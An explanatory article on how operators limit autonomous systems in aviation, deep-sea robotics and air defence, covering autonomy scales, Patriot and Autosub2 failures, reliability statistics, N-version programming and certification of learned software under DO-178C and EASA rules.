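# Safety limits on autonomy in aviation, deep-sea and military operations

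## What does autonomy mean when lives and costly equipment are at risk?

An autonomous system is a machine that can choose some of its own actions within limits that people set. Aircraft, undersea robots and weapons have had such functions, or simpler automatic ones, for decades. Autopilots hold a course, survey robots work for hours with no cable to a ship, and air-defence batteries can launch missiles faster than a crew could decide to. Operators, the people and organisations that run these machines and are responsible for their safe use, still restrict what the machines may do alone. How strict these limits are depends heavily on what a failure would destroy and whether anyone could intervene first.

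On an airliner in cruise, the autopilot steers while the pilots watch. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring systems instead of flying by hand. The office told the Senate that a modern auto-throttle can control engine power from takeoff to touchdown. A failure endangers everyone on board, but the pilots are on board too and can switch the automation off and fly. That safeguard is strong but imperfect. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed short of a runway at San Francisco in July 2013 with its crew in their seats, and the auditors cited it among several recent accidents.

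In 2005, British operators sent Autosub2, an uncrewed and untethered 3.6-tonne robot submarine, under the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. When it got into trouble it headed for the surface, but Fazackerley (2005), in *The ice pack may shut the door in our face*, reported that 200 metres of ice lay above it. A beacon gave the team its exact position, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*, but they had no way to retrieve it and lost £1.5 million of equipment. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributed the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle but could not identify the cause without examining the wreck. The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* reports the later loss of Ran, another autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), which had first gone under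 Thwaites Glacier in 2019.

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can kill people who have no part in running it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a US Army psychologist who has worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three aircrew deaths. The Patriot crews could have intervened, since an operator can abort even a missile in flight, but they had very little time and no clear sign that they should.

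### Automation, autonomy and the task

Automation here means a machine carrying out a task by fixed procedures that people specified in advance. Autonomy means a machine's freedom to choose its own actions in a task, within limits that people set. An undersea robot that follows a list of waypoints is automated, while one that works out its own way around an obstacle has some autonomy in navigation.

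Usage in the field is looser than this. *Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, applies "automation" to any function that a human used to perform and a device now performs independently, which covers nearly everything. The Defense Science Board (2016) used a narrower definition, in which a system is automated if its rules permit no deviation, while an autonomous system must be able to compose and select among different courses of action. Four years earlier, the same committee had used "autonomy" for both.

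The Patriot's engagement logic consists of algorithms that engineers wrote in advance, so its automatic mode is automation under the narrower definition. Yet Hawley calls it "lethal autonomy" because it can apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. He is referring to what the machine is permitted to do, while the Board is referring to its capacity to work things out. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separate two similar senses in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without outside help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and a Mars rover had little of it because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. For safety, permission usually matters more, because a crude rule with authority to fire can do more harm than a sophisticated planner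 that needs human approval. Legal definitions of autonomous weapons also tend to depend on permission.

A vehicle is autonomous only with respect to a particular task. Johnson and colleagues describe autonomy as "a relationship between the machine and a task in a given situation". Their example is the driverless cars that competed in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race organised by the Pentagon's research agency. A car that finished the course was "fully autonomous" at that task, but it could not have gone to the shop for groceries. Some of the losing cars could follow a road but not cope with traffic. They would also be fully autonomous if their task were only to follow an empty road, and almost any machine would qualify if its task were narrow enough.

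A military drone may be allowed to plan its route, and to fly home by itself if it loses the link to its operator, but not to release a weapon until a person approves. A single level of autonomy for the whole drone is therefore not a useful description. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), who worked on a crewed spacecraft at NASA, based their design method on setting a level of autonomy for each function separately. They criticized earlier work for treating complete independence from people as the goal of every system.

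### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of autonomy came from the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. They did not think anyone then knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for such work. They looked instead for intermediate arrangements that would capture some of the benefit, and set out ten. Later authors usually print them in a condensed form, along these lines:

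| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts by itself after allowing a limited time for a veto | The veto |
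| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | Whatever the report allows |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for preventing accidents. At level 5 a person is *in the loop*, and the machine acts only after that person approves the action. At level 6 a person is *on the loop*, and the machine acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. If the operator is distracted or confused and does nothing, a level 5 machine does not act, but a level 6 machine goes ahead. The Patriot can be switched between the two levels. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire without authorisation (level 5), and in automatic mode it will fire unless someone halts it (level 6). From level 7 upwards,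 nobody can veto the machine's actions.

Sheridan and Verplank's title for their table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as closing a gripper on a valve. Later researchers applied the table to whole missions and whole teams. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's remark that people had taken its levels more seriously than expected.

Stretched in this way, the ladder obscures several things. It combines different kinds of work, such as finding the options, choosing one, acting on it and reporting back. The order of the rungs is also doubtful. Level 3 ranks low because the computer only shortens a list of options, but if the person has no other way of learning what the options are, the filtering has largely settled the choice. The ladder also treats work as a sequence of turns, although supervision happens at the same time as the work being supervised. The original wording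 of level 6 had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", yet, as Johnson and colleagues noticed, the accompanying list of functions did not include stopping, which is almost the only job of an operator on the loop.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) partly solved this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so that designers could automate each function to a different extent. A drone might then have a high level of automation for gathering images and a low level for deciding to strike.

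The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went much further and recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The board had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and thought them counter-productive. The studies focused on the computer rather than on how computer and operator work together, and they implied that a vehicle stays at one level for an entire mission, when it can be at several at once. This criticism is right about vehicles but probably too harsh on the ladder, which still describes a single decision well because "level 5 for weapon release" specifies exactly who must do what. Scales of this kind have survived the criticism, and Europe's aviation regulator now sorts AI applications into its own levels.

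### Safety, reliability and predictability

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of death, injury or loss of equipment. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. A system can have either one without the other, though people often treat them as the same quality.

A survey robot that surfaced and called its ship at the slightest sensor irregularity would never hurt anyone or get lost in open water. It would be safe but unreliable, because it would almost never finish a survey. Even its safety depends on open water offering a harmless place to stop. Autosub2 also headed upwards, but it was under an ice shelf, where going up did not lead to safety. An airliner cannot simply stop either.

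The opposite case is a machine that dependably does a badly specified job, and the Patriot of 2003 comes close to it. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot battalions "operated reliably". They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage. But their operating procedure was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attack, while the skies over Iraq held some 41,000 friendly flights and only those nine missiles. A contractor's engineer once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where nobody would expect a friendly aircraft such as a Tornado.

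With about 60 Patriot units deployed, 41,000 flights create up to 2.5 million chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if units mistook friend for enemy only once in a million observations, about two and a half mistakes would be expected. The error rate also depends on the denominator. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, which sounds tolerable, but two in eleven engagements is 18 percent, the figure the U.S. Army Research Laboratory used when it called the rate unacceptable.

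The Patriot's electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, which was an ordinary reliability failure. Some of the blame also falls on parts that worked as designed in the wrong setting, and more reliable parts would not have fixed that problem.

Predictability, the third quality, is how well the operator can say beforehand what the system will do in a given situation. A failure of predictability led to the loss of the F-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to review any launch beforehand, so units kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But in automatic mode, as Hawley recounts, a ready launcher fires if there is a target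 on the screen. One launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

Once the false track existed, the launcher behaved as its designers intended, and an engineer with the manual open could have predicted the launch. The officer either did not know the rule or did not remember it under pressure, so predictability depends as much on the operator's understanding as on the machine's regularity. Airlines had the same problem in the 1990s. The Defense Science Board recalls accidents that occurred because the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around, the manoeuvre for breaking off a landing. Predictable behaviour can also be unsafe. A robot that always surfaces after six hours, wherever it is, is predictable, but it will be lost if it is under an ice shelf at that time.

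### The basic tension

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study listed circumstances in which autonomy is useful, including decisions that must be made quickly, intermittent communications, and dangerous or very long missions. In nearly all of these circumstances, a person would also struggle to correct the machine's mistakes, because autonomy is most useful where people cannot reach the machine, see what is happening to it or react in time.

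A company can often work around its robots' weaknesses by rearranging a warehouse to suit them, giving them the easy jobs and keeping people for the rest. Armed forces must accept the environment as it is, including an enemy who is trying to make their machines fail. The Board warned that using people to compensate for the machines' weaknesses there may be difficult or impossible. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank had similarly expected better computers to take over some human functions and make others more demanding. The historian David Mindell argued something close to this decades later.

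Under ice, a cable lets operators watch a vehicle and intervene, but it also limits how far the vehicle can go. Working without one let Autosub2 travel some 25 kilometres into the cavity beneath the Fimbulisen, but also put it beyond rescue. Its operators did not conclude that such missions were too risky to repeat. In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) asked experts to judge the chance of losing Autosub2's successor, Autosub3, in four different environments, treating the risk as dependent on both the vehicle and its environment. This approach is reasonable when the worst outcome is a large financial loss for a research programme.

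Where the worst outcome is the death of aircrew, the pressure to require human approval is much stronger, but requiring it can also do much more harm. After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain that authorisation, and in Hawley's judgement the order in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. The units launched nothing more in that campaign, and luckily no more missiles came.

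## How reliable must an autonomous system be, and can testing show it?

A machine's failure rate matters more when people have fewer chances to correct it. Civil aviation has the most explicit rules about how low that rate must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft on showing that their systems are safe. Under this guidance, the worse the effects of a failure condition, the rarer it must be. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as having no working cockpit displays, regardless of which faults caused it.

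| Severity | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
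| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, as an average over a flight. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one in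 a billion per flight hour. An aircraft with 300 such conditions could therefore exceed the overall limit threefold even if each met its own limit. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. It does not treat the numbers as accident-rate goals, and has kept them because it considers the safety record of aircraft designed this way acceptable.

A failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour is less extreme than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail this way.

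### Risk that an official may accept

The US military has no equivalent cut-off. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard's severity and probability, then use a matrix to classify the risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low (U.S. Air Force, 2014). They reduce the risk where they can, and an official formally accepts what is left. A separate Pentagon instruction defines who has that authority, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. If mishap reports later show that a hazard is worse than the engineers thought, the revised risk also needs an official's acceptance.

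A weapon can therefore enter service with a risk that would ground an airliner, if someone with authority has signed for it. Littlewood and Strigini saw a reason for lower safety requirements in military systems, because armed forces have to trade protection from the enemy against protection from the system's own faults. The first calls for sophisticated technology and the second for simple, conservative designs. This argument is reasonable when the people who run the risk also get the protection. It is less convincing for the Tornado crew that a Patriot unit shot down, because a representative of missile units does not obviously speak for the aircrew who fly past them.

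### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system has run for T hours without failing, and that it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). If λ were high, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such luck would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

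After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the system fails no more than about three times per 1,000 hours. Showing that it fails no more than once per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years of continuous running for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 systems. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

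Testing works well for less demanding targets. The FAA allows a major failure condition a probability of one in 100,000 per flight hour. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, which a hundred systems running continuously could complete in about four months.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from the observer's prior beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as operating hours accumulate. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will last another t hours. A billion hours without a failure would therefore justify a 50 percent chance of a billion more. The two kinds of statistics give similar results.

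The 3/T rule also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that test conditions resemble those of use. Autonomous systems often violate these assumptions. The US Army would have learned little about how the Patriot would behave over Iraq from failure-free hours against simulated missile salvos. More generally, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

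The software must also stay the same. If 10,000 systems received an update every month, each version would run for about 7.3 million hours, enough for a bound of roughly four failures per 10 million hours. That bound is 400 times too weak for a catastrophic failure condition, and the next update would restart the count. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, so even when a small fix leaves most of the program unchanged, confidence in the new version has to come from either more failure-free operation or an argument that the change is harmless. The FAA relies on such arguments. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it must at least assess the effect on the existing safety analysis, and the outcome can range from a short statement that the analysis still holds to an entirely new demonstration.

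### Why software is hard to measure

Aircraft manufacturers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure from the reliability of parts, rather than by testing for billions of hours. If an aircraft needs only one of two pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided that nothing makes them fail together. Two copies of the same program do not offer this protection, because they contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same inputs.

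In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

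One proposed shortcut was to track a program's improvement as programmers fix its bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. Six fixes had cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to under 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the twenty-third bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

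Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

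A bridge designer can allow for unknowns by adding steel. Software usually has no equivalent margin, since a program can process a billion inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an unlucky combination of values. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that software could still be very reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could have rigorously established in advance that the switches would be this reliable.

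### Do separately written programs fail separately?

N-version programming is meant to avoid the mistakes that copies of a program share. Different people each write a version of the program, and the system runs all the versions together and takes a majority vote. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs, so at one run per second the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its failure probability could be anything from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

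Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests.

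Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, and the one written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

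Because some inputs are harder than others, two versions can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never influence each other. Suppose that one input in 100 is tricky, that each version has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a tricky input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Independent failures would coincide on one input in a million, but these coincide on one in 10,000. One of the student programs' shared faults was of this kind. To check whether three points lay on a line, several programmers tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

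Advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had been cautious in the original paper, noting that the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, that the result might not extend to other applications, and that voting might still help, though by less than the theory predicted. Butler and Finelli pointed out that in all such experiments, researchers can only observe coincident failures that are fairly common. They can therefore refute independence in mediocre software but never confirm it in software reliable enough for an airliner.

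Language models have now made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five tools and three programming languages. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two of the 48 accepted programs to fail together, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Ron and colleagues still consider the technique useful, because taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures; the other 47 averaged only about 173. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

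Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five versions of a program raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from a single model, the share fell below 30 percent. Voting therefore improves reliability, but multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs is not a valid way to show how reliable they are together.

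Using separately written programs is a more dependable safeguard when a disagreement between them triggers a safe response. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long. The crew then had backup procedures for landing. Neither program has to be right when they disagree, but the arrangement cannot detect an error that both make.

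### Can prior evidence fill the gap?

Assessors usually know the design, the results of earlier checks and perhaps the record of similar products, and a Bayesian calculation can take this knowledge into account. But for failure rates around one in a billion, the result depends almost entirely on the assessor's prior belief, and few people could honestly say what probabilities they assign to such tiny rates.

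Conservative Bayesian inference deals with part of this problem. The assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support, then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to driverless cars, combining road testing with evidence from design and verification.

A simple case shows what the method can achieve. Suppose that an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults at all, and has no view about the other 10 percent. The least favourable assumption is that, if the program does have faults, it fails only slightly more often than once in a billion hours, since that would be hardest to detect. After T clean hours, the confidence that the target has been met is at least

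0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−T / 1,000,000,000))

An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident would reach 95 percent after about 750 million hours of operation, a quarter of what an assessor with no prior opinion would need. Even with 10,000 systems running continuously, that five-point gain would take more than eight years.

The initial 90 percent also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who relies on a development method that has succeeded in all n previous projects. If the assessor starts from ignorance, the probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so 90 percent requires eight successes. Each of those eight products would have had to meet the billionth target, and nobody could have shown that by testing them either. The new project might also differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

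It can also be unclear what counts as a failure in learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) analysed a classifier that monitors a driverless car and either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The classifier can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none (a nuisance activation), and operating logs may record a failure without recording which kind it was. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

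Better logs would help but cannot settle every case. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked, and the answer depends on their model of the traffic. Conservative Bayesian inference works best for showing how little the evidence supports. Salako and Muhammad also describe a more practical use, in which a developer starts with a small deployment, claims safety only for a limited period ahead, and expands as hours without incident accumulate. This limits the harm if the claim is wrong, though the first users still face an unmeasured risk.

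### Simulated hours

In a simulator, 10,000 copies of a system running at a hundred times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing could work for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. Flight controls read their sensors ten or more times a second, and real-time programs tended to use all the computing power available, which left little room to speed up the tests. Cheaper computing has weakened that objection, but someone must still determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

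The more serious problem is that the simulator may not match the real world. If it leaves out a situation that causes a crash once in 10 million hours, no amount of simulation will reveal that crash. Showing by observation that the simulator leaves out no such situation, including those that cause a crash only once in a billion hours, would take billions of hours of real operation.

Developers can also generate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then correct the result for how rare they are. This finds failures efficiently, but estimating a failure rate this way requires good figures for how often each situation occurs, and those figures are poorest for the rarest situations. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically depend on detailed data or validated simulation models, and they cite other researchers who want firmer statistics for deciding when to stop testing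 and how far to trust the simulator. Even billions of simulated hours without a failure are therefore weak evidence that a system has no problems, although a simulated failure is good evidence that it has one.

### Assurance of the development process

Aviation regulators regulate how manufacturers build software instead of requiring a measured failure rate. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states the system might enter. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, in which they write down the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the one-in-a-billion failure limit for civil aircraft excluded software faults, and they thought this exemption unreasonable wherever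 engineers otherwise quantify risk.

Other industries face the same difficulty. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard's accompanying guidance says very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

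NASA researchers argued that because nobody can measure a failure probability as low as one in a billion, developers of life-critical systems must use the most rigorous methods available. They meant formal methods, which include mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every input, which testing cannot do. Littlewood and Strigini objected that proofs can contain errors, though they expected better tools to reduce that problem. More fundamentally, they argued that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, a correct proof that Autosub2 would head for the surface in an emergency would not have shown that it could get there, because there was ice above it.

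The best evidence for development assurance is the service record that the FAA cites. That record also reflects fail-safe design, trained crews and long experience with similar aircraft, so it cannot show how much the software process contributed. It also comes mostly from software that people wrote as explicit rules, which a reviewer can trace to a requirement. Learned components have no such rules to trace, and standards bodies have begun to issue separate guidance for such components, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles.

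Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either give up on measuring such reliability or lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach, and they liked neither option. For autonomous functions, the requirement can be lowered without necessarily accepting more deaths. If a pilot or a simpler device can reliably catch a failure, its severity may drop from catastrophic to major, and the number of failure-free hours needed may drop from 3 billion to 300,000. Safety then depends on that pilot or device. The FAA gives credit for a pilot's intervention only if it requires no exceptional skill or strength and does not compromise the crew's other safety tasks.

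## How can software that learned its behaviour be approved for aircraft?

The main standard for development assurance of aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it. DO-178C relies on developers writing down what the software should do before they program it. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, so no such description exists for most of what it does, and regulators have to decide what other evidence to accept.

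### Tracing each requirement to code and test

A DO-178C project begins with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Developers break these into low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from directly. They then write the code and test it against the requirements. They also record links between requirements, code and tests, so that a reviewer can find the code and tests for any requirement, or the requirement that justifies any line of code.

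Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code is a single condition. Testers try 499, 500 and 501 feet, with the gear up and down. They don't need to try 300 feet, because anyone who reads the code can see that it treats 300 and 499 feet alike.

Testers also measure how much of the code their tests exercised. If the tests never reach some piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. The required rigour depends on the worst failure condition that the software could cause:

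| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target for the code |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

At level A, the gear warning needs at least three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Only the first should sound the warning, and each of the others differs from it in one condition.

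### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. For example, a network could be trained to find the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose.

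Its high-level requirement, to locate the corners of the runway to within a few pixels, is easy to write. But nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, so thousands of labelled images stand in for the definition. The chain breaks at the low-level requirements, because no engineer can state what each weight should be and why.

The code can still be traced to a requirement to multiply certain numbers and add them up, but this doesn't help, because the same code could run a network that recognises cats. Coverage also becomes meaningless, since processing a single image can execute practically every line. DO-178C has rules for data that developers load separately from the code. These work well for a table of runway coordinates, where someone can look up the correct value of each entry, but a network's weight has no correct value on its own.

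The behaviour between test points is also unknown. A network that finds the runway in two similar images may still miss it in a third that lies between them, and engineers cannot discover this by reading the code. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that the method used for conventional software, passing requirements down from system to component, may not fully describe learned behaviour.

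### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1, assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Decides |
| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees it |
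| 3, advanced automation | Runs automated operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

These levels describe how much authority a system has, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A level 1 system that gives a crew the wrong landing distance can contribute to a crash, while a level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs may be harmless if an inspector checks its results. EASA therefore wants the amount of assurance work to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output, the tool itself may need no qualification.

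### Learning assurance

EASA's main guidance so far is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, which runs to 283 pages and covers levels 1 and 2. In place of the missing link between requirement and code, EASA introduced what it calls learning assurance: evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. For the runway camera, the stages would go roughly like this:

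1. Developers state what the network must do and set its operating limits, such as daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility and paved runways.
2. They collect and label images, then check that the labels are right and that the images cover the operating limits in realistic proportions. They keep separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. They choose the network's structure, the training method and the performance targets, and record their reasons.
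4. They train the network.
5. They run the trained model on the test images, which it has never processed before, and check that small changes to an image do not cause large changes in the answer.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, often by rounding its weights to fewer digits. DO-178C works normally for the code they write at this stage.
7. They test the converted model on that computer, because rounding can change its answers, and integrate it into the wider system.
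8. Independent reviewers check that the data and the training satisfied the requirements from the first stage.

Approval depends mostly on the data. If the network makes no mistakes on a million test images, the 3/T rule for clean records gives an upper bound of about three errors per million. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 1,800 during a three-minute approach, so at that bound about one approach in 185 would include a wrong answer. Designers can combine successive images to filter out isolated errors. But low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, causing consecutive errors that this filtering can miss.

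Even this bound holds only if the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter. Developers can check that the images cover the conditions they listed, such as wet and dry runways, but not conditions that nobody thought to list. A DO-178C reviewer can find out why a program responds as it does, whereas learning assurance mostly shows that the developers took care and that the model worked on a sample. That evidence is useful, but it is weaker than what a DO-178C review provides for failures of the same severity.

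EASA has also noticed that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules and facts that the system reasons from.

### The state of the European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It was responding to the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that also amends Europe's basic aviation regulation. The proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. It applies to levels 1 and 2 and contains specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

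The specifications are generic and change little for an aircraft manufacturer on their own. A second proposal is supposed to connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from the airworthiness of new aircraft to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

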